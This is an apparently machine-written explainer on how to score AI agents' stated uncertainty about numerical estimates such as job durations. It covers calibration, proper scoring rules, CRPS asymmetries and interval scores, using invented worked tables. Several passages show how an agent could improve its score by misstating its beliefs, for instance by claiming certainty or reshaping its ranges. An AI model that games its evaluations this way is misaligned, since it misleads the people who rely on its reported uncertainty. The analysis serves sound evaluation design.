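# Scoring whether AI systems know how wrong their numerical estimates will be

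## What is being scored when an AI system says how wrong its number may be?

People ask AI systems to estimate many numbers that nobody knows yet, such as the hours a software job will take, the cost of a building, or the true value behind a noisy measurement. A system can give only an estimate, or it can also state how far off it expects the estimate to be. Weather forecasters and measurement scientists worked out most of the methods for checking such statements long before language models existed. The basic procedure, which also applies to AI, is to collect many of these statements, wait for the outcomes, and compare the actual errors with those the system expected.

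An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a code editor. Suppose a manager asks one how long a piece of software will take to build. The agent answers 20 hours, give or take 4, and the job takes 18. The agent stated its uncertainty of 4 hours beforehand, but its error of 2 hours was unknown until the job ended. Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, a manual for the US national measurement institute, call a result complete only when it is accompanied by a quantitative statement of its uncertainty. They also warn against confusing uncertainty with error, because a result can happen to be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty. If the agent had answered "20 hours, give or take 15" and the job had taken exactly 20, the accurate estimate would not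 prove that 15 was too cautious.

Subtracting the estimate from the outcome gives an error of −2 for this job and a positive error for any job that overruns. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023), a primer for chemists, subtracts in that order. The terminology appendix of NIST's *TN 1297* (1994) subtracts the outcome from the estimate, so anyone comparing sources has to check the sign convention.

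Some tests of AI systems ask only for an estimate, not for how wrong it may be. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, allowing only one number per answer, and then timed separate runs. The forecasts missed by a typical factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the agent, but they can't show whether the agents had any idea they could be so far off. An agent that thought its estimate could easily be four times too high and an agent that was certain of its estimate would both answer "15 minutes".

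The difference matters to whoever acts on the number. Valentin's *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes a robot near a cliff. If the robot has only a single figure for its position, it may drive over the edge, but if it also has a measure of uncertainty, it can keep a wider margin when the uncertainty is large. Jørgensen's *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* points out that a planner given only a single estimate of 1,000 work-hours cannot tell how much to set aside to be 80% sure of not running out. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's use of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for, can vary more than tenfold between runs of the same task, so even an agent that knew everything about the task in advance would have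 to state a range.

### The forms a statement can take

A system can state its uncertainty most fully as a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of the unknown number. Other forms summarize that distribution, and each leaves out some of its information.

A mean and a standard deviation make the shortest useful summary of a probability distribution. The standard deviation is the square root of the expected squared distance between outcome and mean, so it works as a typical size of error. The pair doesn't specify the distribution's shape. Suppose an agent estimates the time a job will take, giving a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 20. A normal, bell-shaped curve would put 16% of the probability on negative times, so the agent cannot sensibly intend one. Some lopsided shape with a long tail of overruns must be closer to the truth,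 but many such shapes have the same mean and standard deviation.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) also had language models choose the shape of the distribution, which could be normal, lognormal (a skewed curve for quantities that stay above zero, such as company valuations) or beta (for proportions). Asking for more detail gives models more ways to make mistakes. For example, the lognormal takes its parameters on a logarithmic scale, and the researchers warn models in the prompt that entering 30 to mean 30 dollars would give a median of about 10 trillion dollars.

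In another version of the test, agents had to give five quantiles, which are values that the unknown number has a given chance of falling below, here 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95%. Quantiles make it easy to see whether the uncertainty is lopsided, but they don't show how far it extends below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile. An agent whose 95% quantile is 30 hours might put the worst plausible case at 35 hours or at 300.

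Then there is the prediction interval, a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability: "90% sure it will take between 12 and 28 hours". On its own it does not show where inside the range the outcome probably lies, or whether the remaining 10% splits evenly between early finishes and overruns. Valentin uses centred intervals, which leave equal probability on either side, and that is a sensible default as long as everyone knows about it. Converting a range into a standard deviation takes further assumptions. The range from 12 to 28 has a half-width of 8 hours. By the conversion rules that Taylor and Kuyatt list, it corresponds to a standard deviation of

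- 2.7 hours, if the curve is normal and the range holds practically all of it;
- 4.1 hours, if the curve is normal and the range holds 95%;
- 4.6 hours, if the outcome must fall in the range and every value in it is equally likely;
- 11.8 hours, if the curve is normal and the range holds only half.

A range without a confidence level is therefore close to useless for scoring, and even a stated level may carry little meaning. Jørgensen hired 62 software developers to estimate the same project, and randomly assigned them to give ranges they were either 98% or 80% sure of. Judging by past errors in two sets of real projects and tasks, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges. The median width was 0.44 of the estimate in the 98% group and 0.40 in the 80% group. Jørgensen interprets this as the developers ignoring the percentage, which is a different fault from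 overconfidence in their estimates. It takes little effort to check an AI system for the same fault by asking it for ranges at both levels and seeing whether they differ.

A system can also report samples, such as a hundred simulated durations or the set of possible positions that a robot's tracking software maintains. Anyone can compute a mean, a quantile or a probability of overrun from them without specifying the shape of the distribution. But a hundred samples give almost no information about an overrun with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

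Whatever the form, the question and the answer have to be about the same uncertainty. Renda and colleagues asked for averages, such as the mean weight of American adults with certain medical conditions, and told the models to describe their uncertainty about the average, not how much individual people vary. The two can be very different. For example, a firm may know its average job length to within an hour but have little idea how long the next job will take.

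### Calibration, sharpness and bias

The usual terms come from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur, so it depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the stated distributions or intervals are. It depends only on the forecasts, so a manager could measure it before any job had finished. Gneiting and his colleagues advise making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

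One of their toy examples shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each day a number is drawn from a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The curve's centre also varies from day to day, around zero with standard deviation 1. The first forecaster sees the day's centre and states the correct curve. The second ignores the day's information and always states the long-run curve, centred on zero with variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense that 90% of outcomes land in their 90% intervals. But the second forecaster's intervals are 41% wider, and they are the same every day, so they don't help distinguish one day from another.

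Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, is the simplest check on calibration. Researchers in software estimation call it the hit rate. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken imagine two developers with hit rates of 68% and 70%. The first developer's ranges are half as wide as the second's, and they consider them clearly more useful for planning.

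If coverage falls short of the stated level, the usual diagnosis is overconfidence, meaning that the stated uncertainty is smaller than the errors that follow. Tests have found this in language models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, an agent gave 90% ranges for its own token use before it started, and these contained 52.7% of outcomes.

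Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. One of the agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast about three times its actual running time on average, and the other two about 1.3 and 1.4 times. A user can correct a steady threefold overestimate by dividing by three. Unpredictable scatter can't be corrected this way, so an honest range has to be wider to account for it. The two faults are hard to separate in practice, because an interval of the right width in the wrong place will also miss too often.

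A single job shows almost nothing about whether an agent knows how wrong its estimates will be. If an agent's 90% intervals are calibrated, one outcome in ten should fall outside them, and if its intervals never miss, they are probably too wide. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that an estimate can be compared with an actual value, but a range cannot be compared with an "actual range" because nobody ever observes one. A bad miss may come from a job that was hard to predict rather than from a poor forecaster. Small errors are no clearer as evidence, since Pernot notes that they are compatible with both small and large stated uncertainties, while large errors should come with large ones. The evidence therefore has to come from many cases, and even then an average can mislead, because uncertainties that are too large on some cases can cancel out others that are too small.

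### How this differs from a yes-or-no confidence

Much research on AI confidence covers only forecasts of whether a system will succeed, where the outcome is yes or no and the forecast is a single probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the probability that they would complete a task, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%.

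A score for a numerical estimate should reflect how far the estimate missed, which a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. The agent in the earlier example gave a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4. If its curve is normal, it should put the chance of the job finishing within 24 hours at 84%. A job that takes 25 hours and a job that takes 90 both count as "no", but the customer will see a difference, and the two results are very different evidence about the agent. A 25-hour job is 1.25 standard deviations from the mean, which is unremarkable, while a 90-hour job is 17.5 standard deviations away, which is all but impossible on the curve the agent stated. The score also has to account for the width of the range, or an agent could do perfectly by quoting "between 1 and 10,000 hours" for everything. Scoring rules are designed to weigh the size of the miss and the width together.

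Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, explain that yes-or-no outcomes have one universal notion of calibration. There is more than one notion with as few as three possible outcomes, and a hierarchy of them for quantities such as hours. The strictest requires outcomes to behave like random draws from each distribution the system states. A weaker one requires only that ranges between quantiles contain outcomes at the stated rate overall, and a coverage count tests only this weaker notion. The forecaster who ignored the day's information meets even the strictest notion, because outcomes over all the days follow the long-run curve exactly, but that forecaster's predictions lack sharpness.

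### Ten invented jobs

Suppose an agent forecasts how long ten software jobs will take. For each job, it gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, so its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. The second-to-last column shows the standardised error z, which is the outcome minus the mean, all divided by the standard deviation. All times are in hours.

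| Job | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Outcome | z | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 11 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 13.4 to 26.6 | 18 | −0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 6.4 to 9.6 | 10 | 2.0 | no |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 31.8 to 48.2 | 52 | 2.4 | no |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 10.1 to 19.9 | 14.1 | −0.3 | yes |
| 6 | 30 | 4 | 23.4 to 36.6 | 35.2 | 1.3 | yes |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 8.7 to 15.3 | 9.8 | −1.1 | yes |
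| 8 | 25 | 5 | 16.8 to 33.2 | 26 | 0.2 | yes |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 4.4 to 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.1 | no |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 33.6 to 66.4 | 57 | 0.7 | yes |

Dividing each miss by the stated standard deviation changes which misses look bad. Job 4 overran by 12 hours and job 9 by only 3.1, but job 9 is the worse failure relative to the agent's stated uncertainty, because the agent gave a standard deviation of one hour for it. Job 10 overran by 7 hours but stayed well within its range.

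An agent that believes its own figures must expect z squared to average 1, whatever the shape of the curve, because the squared standard deviation it states is the squared error it expects. For these ten jobs the average is 2.34. Coverage also suggests overconfidence, with 7 of 10 outcomes inside intervals that should contain 9 of 10 in the long run. A few jobs account for most of the z squared total, however, and without job 9 the average drops to 1.53.

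The errors on these jobs were larger than the agent predicted, but it is harder to tell whether the agent is habitually overconfident. All three outcomes outside the intervals were overruns, and seven of the ten jobs ran over, so the errors may come more from means that were too low than from standard deviations that were too small. If an agent had exactly the right spread but set every mean one standard deviation too low, its 90% intervals would contain about 74% of outcomes and its z squared would average 2, which is close to the results here. The agent may also be well calibrated and have been unlucky on these jobs. When Valentin drew samples of ten outcomes from a forecaster constructed to be perfect, some of the samples made it look overconfident.

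## Which scores reward an honest probability distribution?

The ten invented jobs had an average z squared of 2.34, where an honest agent would expect 1. That average would make a bad target, because an agent could push it close to zero by overstating every standard deviation. A score that is safe for ranking agents has to balance the penalties for wide distributions and for misses so that an agent does best by stating what it believes.

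### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated distribution and an outcome and returns a number. Lower is better here, although some influential older papers use the opposite sign. Suppose an agent believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q but states a distribution P. Write S(P, Q) for the average score that P would earn if outcomes really followed Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

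so that the agent can't expect to gain by stating anything other than its belief. It is strictly proper if every P other than Q has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the field, credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp.

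A scoring rule can look sensible and still reward a dishonest distribution. Suppose a manager rewards an agent in proportion to the probability density it gave to the outcome. The agent believes in a normal curve with standard deviation 1 but can report one with the same mean and standard deviation s. Its expected reward is proportional to 1/√(2π(1 + s²)), which is 0.28 if it reports honestly and rises to 0.40 as s shrinks to zero. The agent therefore does best by pretending to be certain.

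Taking the logarithm of the density repairs the rule. The log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the density that the agent gave to the outcome y. The proof that it is proper needs only one fact about logarithms, which is that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Let q be the density the agent believes in, substitute p(y)/q(y) for x, and average over outcomes that follow q:

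E[log(p/q)] ≤ E[p/q − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The second step holds because the average of p/q under q is the integral of p, which is at most 1. So if outcomes follow q, stating q gives an expected log score at least as high as stating p. The two scores are equal only if p and q agree, which makes the rule strictly proper. The gap between the expected scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

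For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the log score is

0.92 + log σ + z²/2.

The middle term penalizes width, and the last term penalizes the miss. Job nine was forecast to take 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 1, but took 9.1. Its z was therefore 3.1, and its log score was 0.92 + 0 + 4.81, or about 5.72. With a standard deviation of 2, z would have been 1.55 and the score about 2.81. The extra width would have added 0.69 to the middle term and taken 3.60 off the last. Because the score is a logarithm, the difference of 2.91 means the wider forecast would have given the actual outcome about 18 times as much probability density.

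### When the agent gives only a mean and a standard deviation

Many systems state a mean and a standard deviation without committing to a shape, and the log score needs a shape. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does not. It is

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

where μ is the stated mean, and it simply adds a charge for width to z squared. Job nine scores 9.61 with a standard deviation of 1 and 3.79 with a standard deviation of 2. For a normal distribution the score is twice the log score minus a constant, so the two always rank normal forecasts in the same order.

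The score directly compares the stated variance with the squared error. Let v be the stated variance and M the actual average squared error. The expected score is log v + M/v, and setting its derivative, 1/v − M/v², to zero gives v = M. The agent therefore minimises its expected score by stating a variance equal to its average squared error, whatever the shape of the distribution. Because the score uses only the mean and variance of the stated distribution, it is proper but not strictly proper. Two distributions with the same mean and variance always score the same, even if one has a long tail of overruns.

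If the agent's means are biased, M includes the square of the bias. An agent that sets every mean one standard deviation too low gets its best score by doubling its variance, which makes its standard deviations 41% larger.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS is the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology, and it works with cumulative probabilities instead of densities. For every possible time x, let F(x) be the stated probability that the job will be finished by then. Once the job is over, the right answer is known for every x: 0 for times before the actual outcome y and 1 from y onwards. The CRPS squares the gap between the two and adds up the squares over all times:

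CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the job had finished by x and 0 otherwise. At each single x this is the Brier score, the standard squared-error score for a yes-or-no forecast.

The same view shows why the rule is proper. If the true probability of finishing by x is G(x), the expected squared gap at x is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). The agent cannot change the second term, and it makes the first term zero by stating F = G.

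An equivalent form is easier to compute. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the stated distribution. Then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second offsets part of this based on the forecast's own spread. If the agent states a single value, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the score is in the units of the outcome. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) describes a software package for these calculations and lists exact formulas for many families of distributions.

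The normal case follows in two steps. The difference X − X′ is normal with standard deviation √2 σ, so its average size is 2σ/√π. The average distance from X to y works out as σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z)], where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below z. Together these give

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

For job nine, the CRPS is about 2.54 hours. It falls to about 2.08 hours if the standard deviation is 2 hours. Both scores improve when the agent reports more uncertainty about this job, but the log score halves while the CRPS drops by less than a fifth.

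### What a misstated spread costs

That difference is not peculiar to job nine. Suppose the truth is a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and an agent states the right mean but a standard deviation of s. The average z squared is then 1/s², so the agent's expected log score exceeds the honest one by

log s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

For the CRPS, X − Y is normal with variance 1 + s², where Y is the outcome, and the distance form gives an excess of

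(√(2(1 + s²)) − s − 1)/√π.

| Stated standard deviation (true value 1) | Extra log score | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.20 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The log score penalizes halving the spread two and a half times as much as doubling it, while the CRPS penalizes halving exactly half as much as doubling. The Dawid–Sebastiani penalties are twice those in the log score column, so they are also larger for halving than for doubling.

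Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the CRPS penalizes overstating the spread more than understating it by the same factor. This holds for every shape of distribution, as long as the forecast is a stretched or squeezed copy of the truth. The penalty is the summed squared gap between the two cumulative curves, so swapping forecast and truth leaves it unchanged. Stating a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore gets the same penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. Because the CRPS grows in proportion to the scale, that penalty is twice the one for stating 0.5 when the truth is 1. Doubling the true spread is thus penalized twice as much as halving it, and a tenfold overstatement ten times as much as a tenfold understatement.

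The log score has no such universal rule. It penalizes narrow forecasts more than wide ones for normal, exponential and several other families, but Buchweitz and colleagues show that it penalizes both equally for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and penalizes wide forecasts more for the inverse gamma.

If overconfidence is the danger, the CRPS penalizes it too lightly. As s goes to zero, the agent claims to know the answer exactly, and its log score becomes infinite. But its extra CRPS rises only to 0.234, the same as for an agent whose spread is 2√2 (about 2.83) times too large. In a contest judged by average CRPS, an agent that admits no uncertainty would therefore beat one that triples its honest spread.

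This leaning shows up in real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. The four with the widest distributions each ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, averaging two places higher, while the four with the narrowest ranked at least as high under the CRPS, averaging 1.75 places higher. The leaning also affects systems that developers tune with a score. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025), it is well known that models fitted by minimising the CRPS tend to produce narrower distributions than those fitted by the log score.

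Propriety doesn't prevent any of this, because it guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. It doesn't determine how imperfect forecasts rank against each other, and all real agents are imperfect. It also assumes that the agent's belief already includes doubts about its own model. Suppose an agent has learned that its errors have a standard deviation of 1, but on new jobs the standard deviation is equally likely to be ½ or 2. If the agent has to state a normal curve, its best standard deviation is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. Both scores therefore favor a wider curve, but the CRPS favors much less widening.

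### Choices that change the ranking

The two scores can rank two agents differently on a handful of jobs. Agent A is the one that forecast the ten invented jobs. Agent B states the same means but doubles every standard deviation.

| Job | A's z | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 2.34 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.43 | 3.03 | 1.33 | 2.07 |
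| 3 | 2.0 | 2.92 | 2.11 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.41 | 3.94 | 9.21 | 7.48 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 2.06 | 2.72 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.15 | 3.21 | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| 7 | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.46 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2.55 | 3.23 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 5.72 | 2.81 | 2.54 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.47 | 3.98 | 4.22 | 5.64 |
| Average | | 3.17 | 2.98 | 2.61 | 2.79 |

B does better under the log score and A under the CRPS. Ten jobs are far too few to settle which agent is better, but the disagreement comes from the scores, not from sampling chance.

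Part of the reason is that large jobs dominate an average CRPS. Jobs 4 and 10 make up half of A's total. Job 10 adds more to the average than job 9, even though its z is much smaller, because its standard deviation was ten hours rather than one. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that the CRPS gives more weight to observations with large uncertainty and that this can produce unintuitive rankings. That weighting may suit a firm that pays by the hour, but it is a poor way to test whether an agent knows how wrong its estimates will be on jobs of every size.

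Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that stays proper. With lower scores better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

On the ten jobs, this score puts B ahead by about 0.05. It also reverses the asymmetry, since halving the spread of a correct normal forecast adds a penalty of 0.23 and doubling it adds 0.14. An evaluator who has only samples from an agent, and so can't easily compute a log score, can use this score without penalizing overconfidence too lightly.

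A cruder way to even out the jobs is to divide each CRPS by a number fixed in advance for that job, such as a budget, which keeps the rule proper. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that normalises the CRPS for each task in a similar way. Dividing by the agent's own stated standard deviation would be a mistake, because the agent could then improve its score by stating an enormous one.

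Another option is to score the logarithm of the hours, so that an error by a factor of two counts the same on a short job as on a long one. This can reverse a CRPS ranking too. Suppose a job takes 20 hours, and one agent predicts exactly 10 and another exactly 31. The first has the smaller error in hours (10 against 11), but it is off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of only 1.55. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a similar example in which two wind speed forecasts swap ranks when converted to wind power, which varies with the cube of the speed. Differences in log score don't change under such conversions, because the change of scale multiplies both agents' densities at the outcome by the same factor. An evaluator using the CRPS has to decide beforehand whether to measure errors in hours or as ratios.

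If an agent supplies m simulated durations, X₁ to Xₘ, the obvious estimate of the CRPS replaces both averages in the distance form with averages over the samples. The second average then includes each sample's zero distance from itself, which makes the credit for spread too small. For a normal distribution, this overstates the CRPS by σ/(m√π) on average. With ten samples and a standard deviation of 1, the bias is 0.056, which is more than the penalty for halving the spread. The bias also grows with σ, so it favours narrow forecasts. An agent scored on ten random draws would do best to draw them from a normal curve with only 83% of the standard deviation it believes in. Waghmare and Ziegel correct this by averaging over the m(m − 1) pairs of different samples instead of all m² pairs. The uncorrected formula is still right if the ten values are the agent's whole forecast and not draws from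 an underlying distribution.

Published CRPS figures can also differ by a factor of two because of convention alone. Many systems state quantiles, and each quantile gets a pinball score. If the outcome lands above the stated 90% quantile, the pinball score is 0.9 times the distance between them, and if it lands below, 0.1 times the distance. The CRPS is approximately twice the average pinball score over a fine, even grid of quantiles. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, note that several studies in their field report the average without doubling it and call it CRPS. A score of 5 hours under that convention is equivalent to about 10 hours under the standard one. The interval score, which suits agents that state only a range, belongs to the same family of scores.

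### Scoring only the disasters

Scoring agents only on the cases that turned out badly rewards any agent that always predicts disaster, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows. People tend to judge forecasters this way after a project runs very late, because those are the cases that do harm.

One simulation generated 10,000 outcomes in a setting like the toy example by Gneiting and colleagues. The centre varied from case to case, and the outcomes had a variance of ⅔ around it. The correct forecaster again knew the centre, and the long-run forecaster ignored it. A third forecaster, the "extremist", knew the centre but added 2.5 to it every time.

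| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the extreme ones. This problem is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict. If knowing the centre had let the forecasters predict outcomes almost exactly, the correct forecaster would have scored best even on the extreme cases.

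Scoring only some outcomes breaks propriety. It is equivalent to multiplying each score by a weight w(y), which is 1 for outcomes that count and 0 for the rest. If the agent's belief is the density q, its expected weighted score is the integral of S(P, y)w(y)q(y) over y. Up to a constant factor, this is the expected unweighted score of an agent whose belief is the density proportional to w(y)q(y). Since the original rule is proper, the agent does best by stating that density instead of q. For example, when only jobs over 50 hours count, it should state what it would believe if it already knew that the job would take more than 50 hours.

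The same result applies to the more innocent habit of dividing each score by the outcome to get a relative error. This weights each score by 1/y, where y is the outcome, so short outcomes count more. An agent whose belief is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, would get its best expected score by shifting its whole distribution down by 22%. That is a bad incentive in software planning, where overruns are the worry.

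Evaluators can keep their attention on large outcomes without this side effect. The CRPS adds up yes-or-no scores over all thresholds x, and they can weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Each threshold contributes a proper score with a weight fixed in advance, so the total is proper too. Suppose the weight w is 1 for thresholds above 30 hours and 0 for those below. The total then equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value under 30, in both the forecast and the outcome, with 30. A job that finishes in 12 hours still counts, so an agent that put a lot of probability on 60 hours gets a worse score for the false alarm. Evaluators miss these false alarms when they score only the jobs that ran very long.

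In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting the thresholds above the 95th percentile restored the right order, with averages of 0.018 for the correct forecaster, 0.019 for the long-run one and 0.575 for the extremist, though the first two are very close. In further experiments, statistical tests based on the plain log score often told forecasters apart at least as well as tests based on weighted scores. A score whose weight drops abruptly to zero below a threshold also can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only below it, so Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly.

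Selecting cases by what people knew beforehand avoids this problem. An evaluator can report a separate average score for jobs with a budget over 100 hours, or for jobs that the agent forecast to be long. Grouping jobs by the agent's forecasts gives the agent some control over which jobs are included, so the evaluator should also report the average over all jobs.

No score of this kind can show that the far tail is right. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, another exists with an almost identical expected score and a quite different tail. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a far larger value hardly changes the average score, even though it may make an extreme overrun many times more likely. Weighting the thresholds doesn't guarantee good tails in practice either. When Wessel and colleagues trained models of British wind speeds to be more reliable for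 extreme winds, the models became less reliable for ordinary winds.

### Should a near miss count?

The log score depends only on the density the forecast assigned to the value that occurred. Statisticians call such a score local, and the log score is the only smooth, proper local score for continuous quantities, up to rescaling and an added constant. The CRPS depends on the entire distribution, and its supporters value it for rewarding probability placed near the outcome.

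Suppose a job took 20 hours. One agent estimated 19 hours with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another estimated 100 with a standard deviation of 30. Lower is better on both scores. The log score is 48.6 for the first agent and 7.9 for the second, so it strongly favors the agent that missed by 80 hours over the one that missed by 1. The CRPS favors the first agent, with 0.9 hours against 63. A manager planning a schedule would prefer the CRPS ranking. But the actual time was ten standard deviations from the first agent's estimate, and if someone had relied on that agent's claimed precision, the log score would have been the better measure of the failure.

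Du argues that the credit for nearness is partly an illusion. A forecast gets its best (lowest) CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, even if it gave that value almost no chance. Suppose an agent expects a job to take about 10 hours if an old software library still works and about 30 if it doesn't, with equal chances and a standard deviation of 1 hour around each figure. This forecast treats 20 hours as practically impossible, yet its CRPS is better if the job takes 20 hours (4.7) than if it takes exactly 10 (5.1). A rival forecast of 27 hours with a standard deviation of 3 gives 20 hours far more probability, but its CRPS for that outcome is worse, at 5.3.

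The CRPS is still proper despite these examples. Over many jobs with two-peaked outcomes, the agent that states both peaks correctly will still score better. But the examples weaken the claim that a good CRPS on a particular case means the agent thought an outcome like the actual one was likely. This limitation matters for software jobs, which often go either smoothly or badly.

A practical weakness of the log score is that a single outcome with zero stated density makes the average infinite. For example, an agent that predicts "somewhere between 12 and 28 hours, all equally likely" gets an infinite average score if one job takes 29. Buchweitz and colleagues describe a long-standing disagreement about this penalty. Supporters think it makes forecasters consider every possibility carefully, while critics reply that forecasters end up inventing tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite score.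 If the forecast is a set of samples, the evaluator first has to turn them into a smooth density, and Jordan and colleagues warn that the score for outcomes in the tails can depend heavily on how much smoothing the evaluator chooses.

The CRPS can be in practical units such as hours or euros, but it only loosely tracks how useful a forecast is. Lipiecki and Weron simulated battery trading on forecasts of German electricity prices from 2021 to 2025. The general-purpose model TabPFN-3 had a CRPS of 9.15, clearly better than the 10.70 of a neural network built for that market. Yet under the most cautious trading rule, trading on the neural network's forecasts earned more, about 86,000 euros against 81,000.

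Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, and the case for it is strongest when overconfidence is the main concern. The log score penalizes a normal curve that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor. It also counts small jobs as much as large ones, and changing the units can't reverse its ranking. For agents that state only a mean and a standard deviation, the Dawid–Sebastiani score gives the same protection against overconfidence. The CRPS is also worth reporting because it measures how far off the forecasts were in hours, but an agent that does better on the CRPS and worse on the log score may well be understating its uncertainty.

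## Which scores reward an honest range?

An agent may give only a range, such as "90% sure it will take between 12 and 28 hours", rather than a full distribution or a mean and standard deviation. Counting how often its ranges contain the outcome is a poor way to grade it, because an agent can easily reach the right coverage with useless ranges. If it answers "0 to 1,000,000 hours" for nine jobs and "exactly 7 hours" for the tenth, its coverage will almost certainly be the 90% it claimed. Rewarding only narrow ranges also fails, because a single number would always get the best score.

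An agent scored on both coverage and average width can still improve its score by reporting dishonest ranges. Suppose half of its jobs are easy and half are hard, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 hour on easy jobs and 10 hours on hard ones. Its honest 90% ranges are 3.3 and 32.9 hours wide, or 18.1 on average. If it widens the easy ranges to 5.0 hours and narrows the hard ones to 26.3, its overall coverage stays at 90% and its average width drops to 15.7. The agent now appears more precise and just as well calibrated, but its ranges for hard jobs contain only 81% of outcomes.

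### Building a score from two quantiles

A central 90% range runs from the agent's 5% quantile to its 95% quantile, so a score for ranges can start from a score for quantiles. This is the pinball score from the last section, also known as the quantile loss. If the agent states q as its quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

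To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the agent raises q slightly. Its loss falls at rate τ if the outcome lies above q and rises at rate 1 − τ if the outcome lies below. Let F(q) be the agent's probability that the outcome lies below q. The expected decrease and increase balance when τ(1 − F(q)) = (1 − τ)F(q), which simplifies to F(q) = τ. The agent therefore minimizes its expected loss by stating its true τ-quantile.

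For a range from l to u with confidence level 1 − α, the two quantile levels are α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome lands inside, the two losses add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l).

If it lands outside, the sum is larger by exactly the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. Multiplying everything by 2/α gives the interval score, also called the Winkler score:

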